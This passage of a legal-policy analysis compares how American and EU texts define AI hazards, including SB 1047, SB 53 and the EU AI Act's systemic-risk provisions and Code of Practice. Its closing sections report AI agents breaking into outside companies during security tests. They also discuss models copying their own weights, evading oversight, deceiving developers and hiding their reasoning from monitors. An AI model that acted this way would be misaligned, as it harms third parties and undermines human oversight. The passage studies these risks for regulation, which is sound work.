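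The phrase is a catch-all clause that names the features to compare, much as "comparable severity" did in SB 1047, but it doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), chemists disagreed before a federal court in Colorado about whether a former antidepressant was substantially similar in structure to listed hallucinogens. The judge held the law too vague to apply to that substance, although other courts have generally upheld it.

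In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller has to know. Stephen McFadden had supplied stimulants sold as "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. The appeals court had thought it enough that he intended people to consume them. The Supreme Court disagreed and required proof that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors could prove this in either of two ways:

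- He knew that federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was.
- He knew which substance it was and the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law on analogues.

McFadden argued that the law would be too vague unless the Court required still more knowledge. Justice Thomas answered that the knowledge requirement the Court had adopted already eased any concern about vagueness. That requirement protects a courier who honestly believes that a packet contains real bath salts, but it gives less help to a trained chemist who has drawn both molecules and still can't tell whether a jury will find them substantially similar. The second method of proof doesn't require the chemist to know the substance's legal status.

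Congress took another approach to fentanyl in a July 2025 law, which put a family of related substances in the strictest schedule by describing the changes to the fentanyl molecule that it covers. A chemist can check a molecule against that description without judging how similar it is to fentanyl, but someone can still invent a molecule just outside the family, as the Navalny case showed.

### From listed germs to risky experiments

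Federal law also restricts "select agents", which are listed dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress told the health and agriculture departments to write the list, named factors for them to consider, such as contagiousness and the availability of treatments, and required a review at least every two years. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must register and accept inspections. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) mentions this program as a possible model for AI, but warns that inspections can be slow and that inspectors often aren't independent.

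A pathogen's name does not indicate what a scientist plans to do with it. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The following year the US government adopted a policy that required special review of federally funded research only if it involved both one of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible.

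Officials have since given more weight to what an experiment could produce. In November 2021 the health department added certain laboratory-made combinations of the two SARS coronaviruses to the select-agent list, defining them partly by how they are made. A policy published in May 2024 covered many more agents and had a separate category for work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential.

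On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could make it more harmful or transmissible. The definition covered work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or the ability to infect new hosts. The order gave officials 120 days to produce a new policy, but they missed the deadline in September 2025.

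The order's definition is structured much like an AI hazard definition, with a general standard for severity and a closed list of outcomes. It also creates a similar problem, because a virologist has to predict whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, just as a developer under the first version of SB 1047 would have had to predict what an untrained model could do. The old list of species was incomplete, but a laboratory could apply it by checking which species it was working with.

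### Who may change the list

Every hazard list goes out of date, so its usefulness depends partly on who can amend it and how quickly. The table compares five methods of amending a list.

| Method | Example | Who decides | Main delay or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The 2025 law on fentanyl-related substances | Congress and the president | A bill has to pass |
| Agency rulemaking | Select agents | The health and agriculture departments | Public notice and comment, unless an exception applies |
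| Designation under a statutory power | "Pest" in pesticide law | The head of the Environmental Protection Agency | Notice and an opportunity for a hearing |
| Temporary emergency listing | New street drugs | The attorney general | 30 days' notice; the listing expires after at most three years |
| Treaty amendment | The Novichok agents | Member states | A 90-day period for objections, then 180 days' wait after notification |

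Rulemaking is usually faster than legislation, but it can still take years. Van Arsdale and Frazier collect estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration's average is three and a half years, though a small change to a list might take less time. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

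An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The health department did so when it added the SARS combinations. The addition took effect at once, and the department invited comments afterwards. *Legal Considerations* gives an example closer to AI, from October 2023, when the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Agencies save time this way, but they lose the chance to hear about mistakes beforehand, and a court may later reject their reasons for hurrying.

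American pesticide law uses designation. It defines "pest" to include any insect, rodent, nematode, fungus or weed. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency can add most other forms of life by declaring them pests after finding that they harm health or the environment. The general standard guides the official, and the public can consult the resulting declaration. Under an ordinary catch-all clause, a company may learn only from a court, after it has acted, that an unlisted danger was covered. Designation is clearly better for a company trying to obey the law, but it gives the public no protection from a new danger until the official acts.

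The attorney general may list a drug temporarily, before a permanent listing is complete, when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing lapses unless the government makes it permanent. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that Congress had handed over too much of its own power by allowing this. An AI statute could similarly allow temporary listing of a capability that appears suddenly, with an expiry date in case the first tests turn out to be wrong.

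Congress can also let an outside body keep part of a definition current. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, an independent reference work. Congress can adopt future versions of an outside standard, while an agency's regulations can adopt only a specified version. An AI law could similarly refer to an outside list of capabilities, though developers would have to monitor a document that no legislature had voted on.

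Legal objections to delegation are manageable at present. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and *Legal Considerations* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. Courts also look for clear authorization when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political significance. After *Loper Bright*, a drafter would do best to state the delegated power explicitly in the statute, with criteria like those for Schedule 1. These limits apply to Congress, and states have their own rules about delegation.

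The American AI texts mostly don't give agencies the power to change their lists. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, but only the president could change the order's three examples. SB 1047 and SB 53 left changes to their listed harms to the legislature.

An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that the sponsors removed this power in response to opposition. It would not have applied to the hazard list anyway. In New York and Illinois, too, only the legislature can amend a statutory definition unless the statute gives someone else that power. Executive Order 14409 gives officials the most freedom because they can change its classified test without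 public notice.

SB 53 leaves some of the updating to companies. Large developers must publish frameworks that describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must review these frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can therefore add a new route to a cyberattack to its framework without waiting for California to change the law, but its competitors may choose different thresholds.

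### What chemistry makes easier

After the Salisbury attack, several laboratories independently analysed samples and confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had reported. A pathogen's genetic sequence can similarly identify its species. Kelle notes that officials who aren't chemists may still struggle to match a molecule to a family on the schedules. But two competent chemists with the same sample should agree on its structure, even if they disagree about which other chemicals it resembles.

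Evaluators have to infer a capability from a model's performance on tests because they cannot sample it as they could a chemical. The result may depend on the instructions, the software tools available to the model, and any additional training. If a model fails to help with a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the test may have been poor. Adding "help with biological weapons" to a list therefore differs from adding a molecule, because regulators would also need to specify a test or a level of performance and revise it as testing methods improved.

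Under the analogue law, courts can compare an unlisted drug with a listed one by both structure and effect. AI capabilities could be compared only by effect, because a model's ability has no structure that evaluators can yet compare in this way. The law's knowledge requirement would also work differently for AI. A drug dealer usually knows what the product does, because that is why people buy it, but a developer may not know what a model can do without running expensive tests. A law that punished only developers who knew about a capability would reward those who did not test for it, so a knowledge requirement would need to come with a duty to test.

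The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose also does not transfer easily to AI. It works for chemicals because people usually acquire or keep a poison for a reason, and the type and quantity are evidence of that reason. But a developer trains a general-purpose model for thousands of lawful uses, and the model may have capabilities that nobody intended. If an AI law copied the treaty, the developer of the self-copying model would have nothing to declare, because the schedules would not list self-copying. The developer would not have broken the general ban either, because it never meant the model to do harm.

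## Examples in European Union AI law

The Chemical Weapons Convention states a general ban in its articles and lists the named chemicals in an annex. The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) makes a similar separation. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale danger from such models. To find out what the term covers, a developer has to read an article, a recital, an annex and a voluntary code of practice, which differ in legal force.

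### A definition in four places

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes products that other companies build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

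The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is a general standard with no examples and no numerical threshold for severity. The examples are in Recital 110, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital says that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified by 2024, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

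Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, based on seven criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria, none of which mentions a harm, cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, test results, reach among businesses and the number of users.

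| Text | What it contains | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) | The general standard | Binding |
| Recital 110 | Two open lists of examples | Helps to interpret the article |
| Annex XIII | Criteria for designating a model | Binding on the Commission when it designates |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | Four risks to assess, and a procedure for finding others | Voluntary |

In the invented notification law, a developer has no duty until its model has a dangerous capability. Under the AI Act, computing power or a Commission decision triggers the duties, and the meaning of "systemic risk" mainly determines what the developer must assess. A developer that misunderstands the examples will probably still know that the law applies to it, but its risk assessment may be incomplete. The meaning can also affect whether the duties apply, because a developer whose model exceeds the computing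 threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

The article and the recital are not fully consistent. Small, old models can also produce biased or false text, so it is doubtful that these harms are "specific to" high-impact capabilities. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice called this link to the most advanced models the core of the definition and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. A defender of the recital could answer that an advanced model produces false text more persuasively and in greater volume, so the additional harm is specific to it.

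### What a recital can do to an article

The EU Court of Justice, which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, decided in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but can't be a rule itself. It held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can use a recital to depart from an article, and in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a recital can't justify a reading clearly contrary to an article's wording. Recital 110 therefore can't make ordinary bias a systemic risk if the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" exclude it. But the phrase "society as a whole" is vague, so the recital can help a judge decide what counts as harm to it.

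Under the EU institutions' drafting guide, recitals should give reasons and not contain rules, which may encourage drafters to put examples there. Lawmakers again put examples in a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It bans AI systems that make realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" without consent, subject to several conditions. The article containing the ban doesn't define those parts, but a recital names them after the word "notably".

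Air passenger law shows how much a recital's examples can matter. A 2004 EU regulation requires airlines to compensate passengers for cancelled flights unless "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. The article that sets this rule does not define the phrase, but under Recital 14 such circumstances may, "in particular", occur in cases of political instability, bad weather, security risks, unexpected safety shortcomings and strikes.

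In *Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), an airline had cancelled a flight because of an engine defect, which could count as an unexpected safety shortcoming, one of the recital's examples. The Court held that the list was only indicative and that the listed events did not always produce extraordinary circumstances. To qualify, an event must, like the recital's examples, fall outside an airline's normal activity and be beyond its actual control. Most technical faults fail that test because keeping aircraft in working order is part of an airline's business.

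The Court has since accepted the ash cloud from an Icelandic volcano in *McDonagh v Ryanair* (2013) and a collision with a bird in *Pešková* (2017), neither of which the recital names. But in *Krüsemann v TUIfly* (2018), it rejected a wildcat strike by the airline's own staff, who had called in sick after the company announced a restructuring. Strikes are on the list, but the Court considered this one a normal consequence of running a company.

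These cases give some support to both hypotheses. The Court drew a test from the examples that national judges could apply to volcanic eruptions and collisions with birds, roughly as a drafter would hope. But people waited four years for the Court to identify what the examples had in common, and an airline that relied on the word "strikes" turned out to be wrong.

A European regulator could tell the developer of the self-copying model that Recital 110 mentions models "making copies of themselves". The developer could reply, citing *Krüsemann*, that a named example still has to meet the standard in the article. American drafters who write "includes" usually intend to rule out that reply, but examples in a European recital aren't guaranteed to do so.

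### "In particular" and "such as"

The EU Court normally treats "in particular" as the start of an open list. The treaty article on dominant companies provides that abuse may, "in particular", consist in four practices, including unfair prices and forcing customers to buy unrelated products. In *Continental Can* (1973), an American packaging company argued that the article did not cover its purchase of a competitor. The Court answered that the list "merely gives examples" and that a takeover could be an abuse, because the treaty's purpose was to protect competition itself. The company still won because the Commission had not defined the market properly.

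The EU Court relied mostly on the treaty's purpose, though it also observed that some of the four listed practices hurt consumers only indirectly. An American judge applying *ejusdem generis* might have asked first what the four practices had in common. "Such as" introduces illustrations as plainly as the treaty's wording does, and the Court has no obvious reason to read it differently.

The Court doesn't always look for a common feature, even when the list ends with a catch-all. In *von Hoffmann* (1997), a law professor had worked as an arbitrator, and the Court had to decide whether this fell under a tax rule for the services of consultants, engineers, lawyers, accountants "and other similar services". The Court considered the listed activities too varied to define a class, so it asked whether arbitration served the same purpose as any one of them. A lawyer represents a client, while an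 arbitrator decides between two parties, so the rule did not cover arbitration.

This method avoids the second puzzle because nobody has to find one feature that the whole list shares. But it may leave out dangers that do not resemble any single item. A court that compared self-copying with help in making a biological weapon, and then with an attack on a power grid, could easily conclude that self-copying served the purpose of neither. Wording such as "comparable severity" would give the court a better comparison.

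When EU lawmakers make a list exhaustive, the Court of Justice generally does not add to it. For example, one directive bans discrimination at work on the grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), an employer had dismissed the claimant while she was on sick leave, but the Court refused to add sickness to these grounds by analogy.

Connecting words also matter less in the EU because its laws exist in 24 official languages, all equally authentic. The Court of Justice explained in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. If they diverge, the Court relies on the purpose and general scheme of the law. An argument based on the difference between "including" in one section and "including but not limited to" in another could therefore fail if the Polish text, for example, used the same phrase in both.

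The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the voluntary code's commitments by its purpose, as well as its ordinary meaning and its place among related texts. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. Under this approach, a company that read the list of risks as narrowly as possible would have to explain how its reading served the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and rights.

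### Legal certainty

The nearest EU equivalent of the American vagueness doctrine is legal certainty, a general principle that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The two differ most in what courts do about unclear wording. The EU Court can annul a law that breaches the principle, but it usually clarifies the wording and keeps the law. A national court can't strike down an EU law and has to refer the question to the EU Court.

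In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The Court of Justice upheld the directive because the concept was already part of every member state's legal system, and described it as a patent breach of a duty of care. That reasoning would help less with "systemic risk" from AI models, which the AI Act defines by reference to "high-impact capabilities", because national legal systems have no established concept of such capabilities.

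The law on European arrest warrants lists 32 categories of offence, including sabotage, swindling and "computer-related crime", for which a country must hand over a suspect without checking whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law. In *Advocaten voor de Wereld* (2007), a Belgian lawyers' association argued that the categories were too vague to satisfy the principle that the law must define crimes clearly. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the list because the country that issues the warrant defines the crime in its own law. By contrast, no other law defines the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in more detail.

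The Court also expects more of businesses than of ordinary citizens, much as the American court did in *Hoffman Estates*. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy that had helped other companies run cartels argued that it could not have foreseen a fine, because the ban covered agreements between companies and it did not trade in the products concerned. The Court held that a professional firm could have foreseen this, if necessary after taking legal advice. It would probably reject a similar argument from a developer facing a fine under the AI Act, where fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

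In *Heinrich* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals. The annex contained the EU's list of articles prohibited in cabin baggage. Security staff in Vienna had ordered Gottfried Heinrich off an aircraft in 2005 because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. Under the ruling, the EU probably could not use a classified test like the one in Executive Order 14409 to impose duties on developers.

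### The Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025 as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains the most detailed European list of AI dangers. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks. Appendix 1.4 describes them as follows:

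- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including through lower barriers for malicious people;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

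A signatory that has assessed these four has not finished. It also has to search for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The signatory also considers earlier incidents and near misses.
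2. It analyses each risk's nature and sources. Relevant characteristics include how quickly the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, using the same essential elements as Article 3(65).

Appendix 1.3 supports the second step with lists of possible sources of risk. The capabilities listed include evading human oversight, automating AI research, planning over long periods and self-replication. A separate list covers propensities, which are what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Examples include hallucinating, colluding with other AI systems and resisting changes to its goals. A third group concerns the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

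Listing an item in Appendix 1.3 of the Code does not by itself create a duty. For example, planning over long periods is useful in ordinary work, and a model that does it well may pose no systemic risk. The Code can therefore name many capabilities without making every model that has one a legal problem. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 made a similar distinction between a dangerous capability and a catastrophic risk.

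The four specified risks are a minimum, and the open search extends the assessment beyond them. A signatory compares an unlisted danger with the five types of risk and the elements of systemic risk, so it doesn't have to work out what nuclear weapons and manipulation have in common. The search is hardly necessary for self-replication, because the description of loss of control lists it as a possible source of that risk. The specified risks also show roughly how serious the drafters expected systemic risks to be, as the anchoring hypothesis predicts.

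However, a company can carry out an open search badly and find nothing. The signatory initially decides whether a risk is systemic, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the list short. Regulators can question the result, but they know less about the model than the company does. Companies may also concentrate on the four specified risks, where an omission would be obvious.

The Code is also limited because signing it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that does not sign must show in another adequate way that it complies with the Act, and could propose its own list of risks. The European Union's amending law describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve this one by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies may rely on a code that it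 finds adequate.

### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident with a closed list. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health;
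- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a narrow reading, this leaves a great deal unreported, though people can reasonably disagree about how much. Every item requires a harm or a breach that has already happened, so a model's failed attempt to escape its developer's control does not qualify. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to one of the listed outcomes. If an attack shuts down a power grid for two days and engineers then restore it, the company can argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

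Read broadly, the list covers too much. The word "indirectly" can connect a model with harms several steps away. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems gives the example of a doctor who relies on a mistaken AI analysis of a medical image. The item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so read literally it could cover a minor breach of data protection law. The closed list may therefore lead to reports of small privacy errors but not of the theft of a frontier model.

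The Code partly fills the gap for its signatories by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model's copying of its own weights to outside computers. Signatories must report these breaches within five days. But the Code is voluntary and can't change the Act's definition, so a company that hasn't signed it could still argue that the definition covers only the four listed outcomes. California's SB 53 covers some dangerous deception by a model before anyone is hurt, which neither the Act's list nor the Code's addition clearly covers.

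In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. It is unclear from the officials' remarks whether the companies were obliged to inform them. A break-in that exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, but one that exposed only test answers might not fit any of the four items.

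### The examples that Article 6(5) requires

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, a category separate from models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. However, a system listed in Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

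Lawmakers expected this to be hard to apply. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with a "comprehensive list of practical examples" of high-risk and non-high-risk uses. Negative examples are rare in the American texts, apart from exclusions such as SB 53's for publicly accessible information. Including negative examples could be especially useful because readers can better judge what a category covers when they also see what it leaves out.

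According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May 2026. The draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), has three parts, on general principles, regulated products and the uses in Annex III. The Commission warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. This is hard to reconcile with the word "comprehensive", although no official could list every use of AI in hiring.

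Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 June as the end of the public consultation on the guidelines, but the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gives 23 July. The newsletter also says the final guidelines were expected by the end of 2026. In August, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still listed the guidelines as a draft.

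The amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It excluded Article 6(5) from the delay, so the Commission still had to provide examples. Companies may therefore have a year or more to study the final examples before the rules apply.

It is still uncertain whether the examples make the rules clearer. A lawyer's commentary on the draft, published on Mondaq, says the detailed examples and guidance offer "greater clarity" about how the Commission is likely to apply the thresholds, but the Commission's page on the draft does not report what respondents thought.

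Lawmakers thought the old definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for developers, so the amending law also added negative examples. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

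An AI system that reduces waiting times for a lift counts as a safety component if a failure could make the lift move with its doors open, even though the system optimises performance. The negative examples settle easy cases, such as a system that only chooses the music in the lift, but in hard cases the developer still has to ask whether a failure would be dangerous.

### Which lists the Commission may change

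The Commission can amend some of the Act's lists through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers the legislature gave it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

The Commission's power to amend Annex III is the most important for high-risk systems. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the annex's eight existing areas and its risk is equivalent to or greater than that of the uses already listed. Adding a use outside those areas would require new legislation. The Act provides criteria for comparing risks, including how many people the system could affect and whether they could reverse the result. SB 1047's "comparable severity" clause would have left a similar comparison to each developer.

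The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII and the computing threshold for general-purpose models. It can also amend several annexes on paperwork and procedure (IV to VII, XI and XII) and, since July 2026, Annex XIV, which sorts AI systems into categories for the bodies that assess them. It can't amend Annex I, the list of product laws, so lawmakers had to use the amending law to move machinery from one part of that annex to another.

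The Commission cannot rewrite the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident, or Recital 110. If a new danger emerges, it can bring more models under the Act and encourage changes to the Code, but only the legislature can add to the closed list of serious incidents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other, sent to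 more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

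That dispute is about when the Act starts to apply to a model, and both sides could accept that a large cyberattack is a systemic risk. But the official's answer uses an idea from Article 3(65), an impact on the EU market, so the definition could matter if the case reaches a court. None of these accounts describes a fine or a formal decision that depended on the meaning of "systemic risk" or "serious incident". The high-risk examples can't affect the outcome of a case yet, because the duties they help to explain do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

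## How the lists would treat capabilities they do not name

The incidents that the AI Office began asking about in 2026 were cyberattacks, a danger that the American and European lists all name in some form. Other recent developments fit the lists less neatly. Five cases show how much depends on the wording:

- AI agents break into outside companies' systems during tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.
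- A model persuades people better than human experts do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.
- A model does most of the work of AI research, including work on its own successors.
- A model's reasoning becomes harder for its developer to monitor, a problem OpenAI discussed in September 2026 in connection with its model GPT-6 Astra.
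- AI systems cause more than $1 billion in market losses without anyone breaking the law.

The texts to compare are the definition in Executive Order 14110, the final version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), SB 53 as enacted, and the European Commission's Code of Practice. Only SB 53 and the Code are in use today. Assume that every model is large enough to fall under all four. A reader can then ask five questions in order:

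1. Does the text name the capability?
2. If not, is the list open?
3. What class do the examples imply, and does the capability belong to it?
4. Does the case meet the severity threshold?
5. Does an exclusion apply?

If a capability is named, the next question is about severity. An unnamed capability fails at the second question if the list is closed. Under the Code, "covered" means that a signatory must assess the danger.

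| Case | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Covered: fits the cyber example, and no harm is necessary | Not a critical harm: too little damage. Possibly a reportable incident | Resembles two listed items; depends on the risk of a much larger attack | Covered: cyber offence and loss of control are both specified risks |
| Expert persuasion | Arguable: depends on "serious risk" | Probably not covered: the catch-all requires a grave harm to public safety and security | Not covered: closed list, except for enormous autonomous frauds | Covered: harmful manipulation is a specified risk |
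| Automated AI research | Arguable: the harm is remote | Not a critical harm, but the testing duty mentions it | Not named; arguable if a later model does something listed | Covered: named as a source of loss of control |
| Reasoning that is hard to monitor | Arguable: depends on "obfuscation" | Not a critical harm: nothing has happened yet | Probably not covered: no deception or evasion | Covered: named as a possible source of risk |
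| Lawful market damage | Probably not covered, despite the words "national economic security" | Probably not covered: no crime, and no harm to public safety | Not covered, with one narrow exception | The signatory must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |

The four texts do not all agree on any of the five cases.

### Break-ins during tests

The executive order is the simplest case because its cyber example depends on what a model can do. A break-in that caused no losses would still be evidence of the ability. A developer could object that breaking into a few companies does not show an ability to attack "a wide range of potential targets", but that objection is weak once the model has broken into several different businesses.

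In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the three risks the order highlights "somewhat speculative", though he thought existing models showed early signs of them. By 2026, the cyber example described something that had happened.

SB 1047's item on cyberattacks covers only critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety in the state. Few companies run such systems. The item on autonomous crime fits better, because entering a computer system without permission can be a crime in California. But both items require mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed harm on that scale. The catch-all clause requires comparable severity, so it would exclude lesser harm too.

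The break-ins might still have been a reportable "safety incident" if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. This could include a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls on it. A regulator would say both had happened. The developer could reply that the break-ins revealed an existing risk without increasing it. Accepting that argument would exempt most near misses, which a regulator can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

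SB 53 is the hardest of the four to apply. Its closest listed items are autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that a cyberattack of any size falls outside the list if a human directs it. In a test of hacking ability, staff tell the model to attack something, so a developer could argue that people directed the break-ins. The regulator would answer that staff directed only an attack on a practice target. The regulator has the better argument, since telling a model to attack a practice target is not supervision of its break-ins to other systems.

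SB 53's severity threshold is a bigger obstacle, because the break-ins caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. But the threshold applies to a risk, not a past event. The developer has to consider whether a model that attacked the wrong companies during a test could foreseeably attack something much larger, such as a payment network. If that risk is "material", the model poses a catastrophic risk even though the incident was minor.

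The duty to report incidents mostly covers harm that has already happened. Nobody was injured here, so the developer probably has nothing to report unless the agents deceived somebody. The item on deception excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking is not designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer during one could still fall under the item.

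The statute requires both the listed conduct and the severe harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty and damage threshold as one of several alternative kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside help with weapons and autonomous crime. A company that relied on that explainer would instead conclude that any autonomous cyberattack counts, even one that did little harm. A closed list can therefore still mislead readers who overlook how it connects to the threshold.

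The Code avoids most of these difficulties because signatories must assess cyber offence and loss of control whether or not anything has gone wrong. The break-ins are evidence for that assessment even if they count only as near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

### Persuasion better than an expert's

The executive order doesn't name persuasion, but the phrase "such as by" leaves its list open. A developer could argue that charities and political campaigns persuade people every day, and that raising more donations is not a task that endangers the country. A regulator could answer that chemistry is also useful, and that a hostile government could use persuasion against voters or soldiers.

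The order's examples don't help much in deciding whether it covers persuasion. The third example mentions deception, which is somewhat similar, but only as a way for a model to evade human control. A model that sways voters on its owner's instructions is not evading human control. The two sides would still have to argue about whether persuasion poses a "serious risk" to security, just as they would if the order had no examples.

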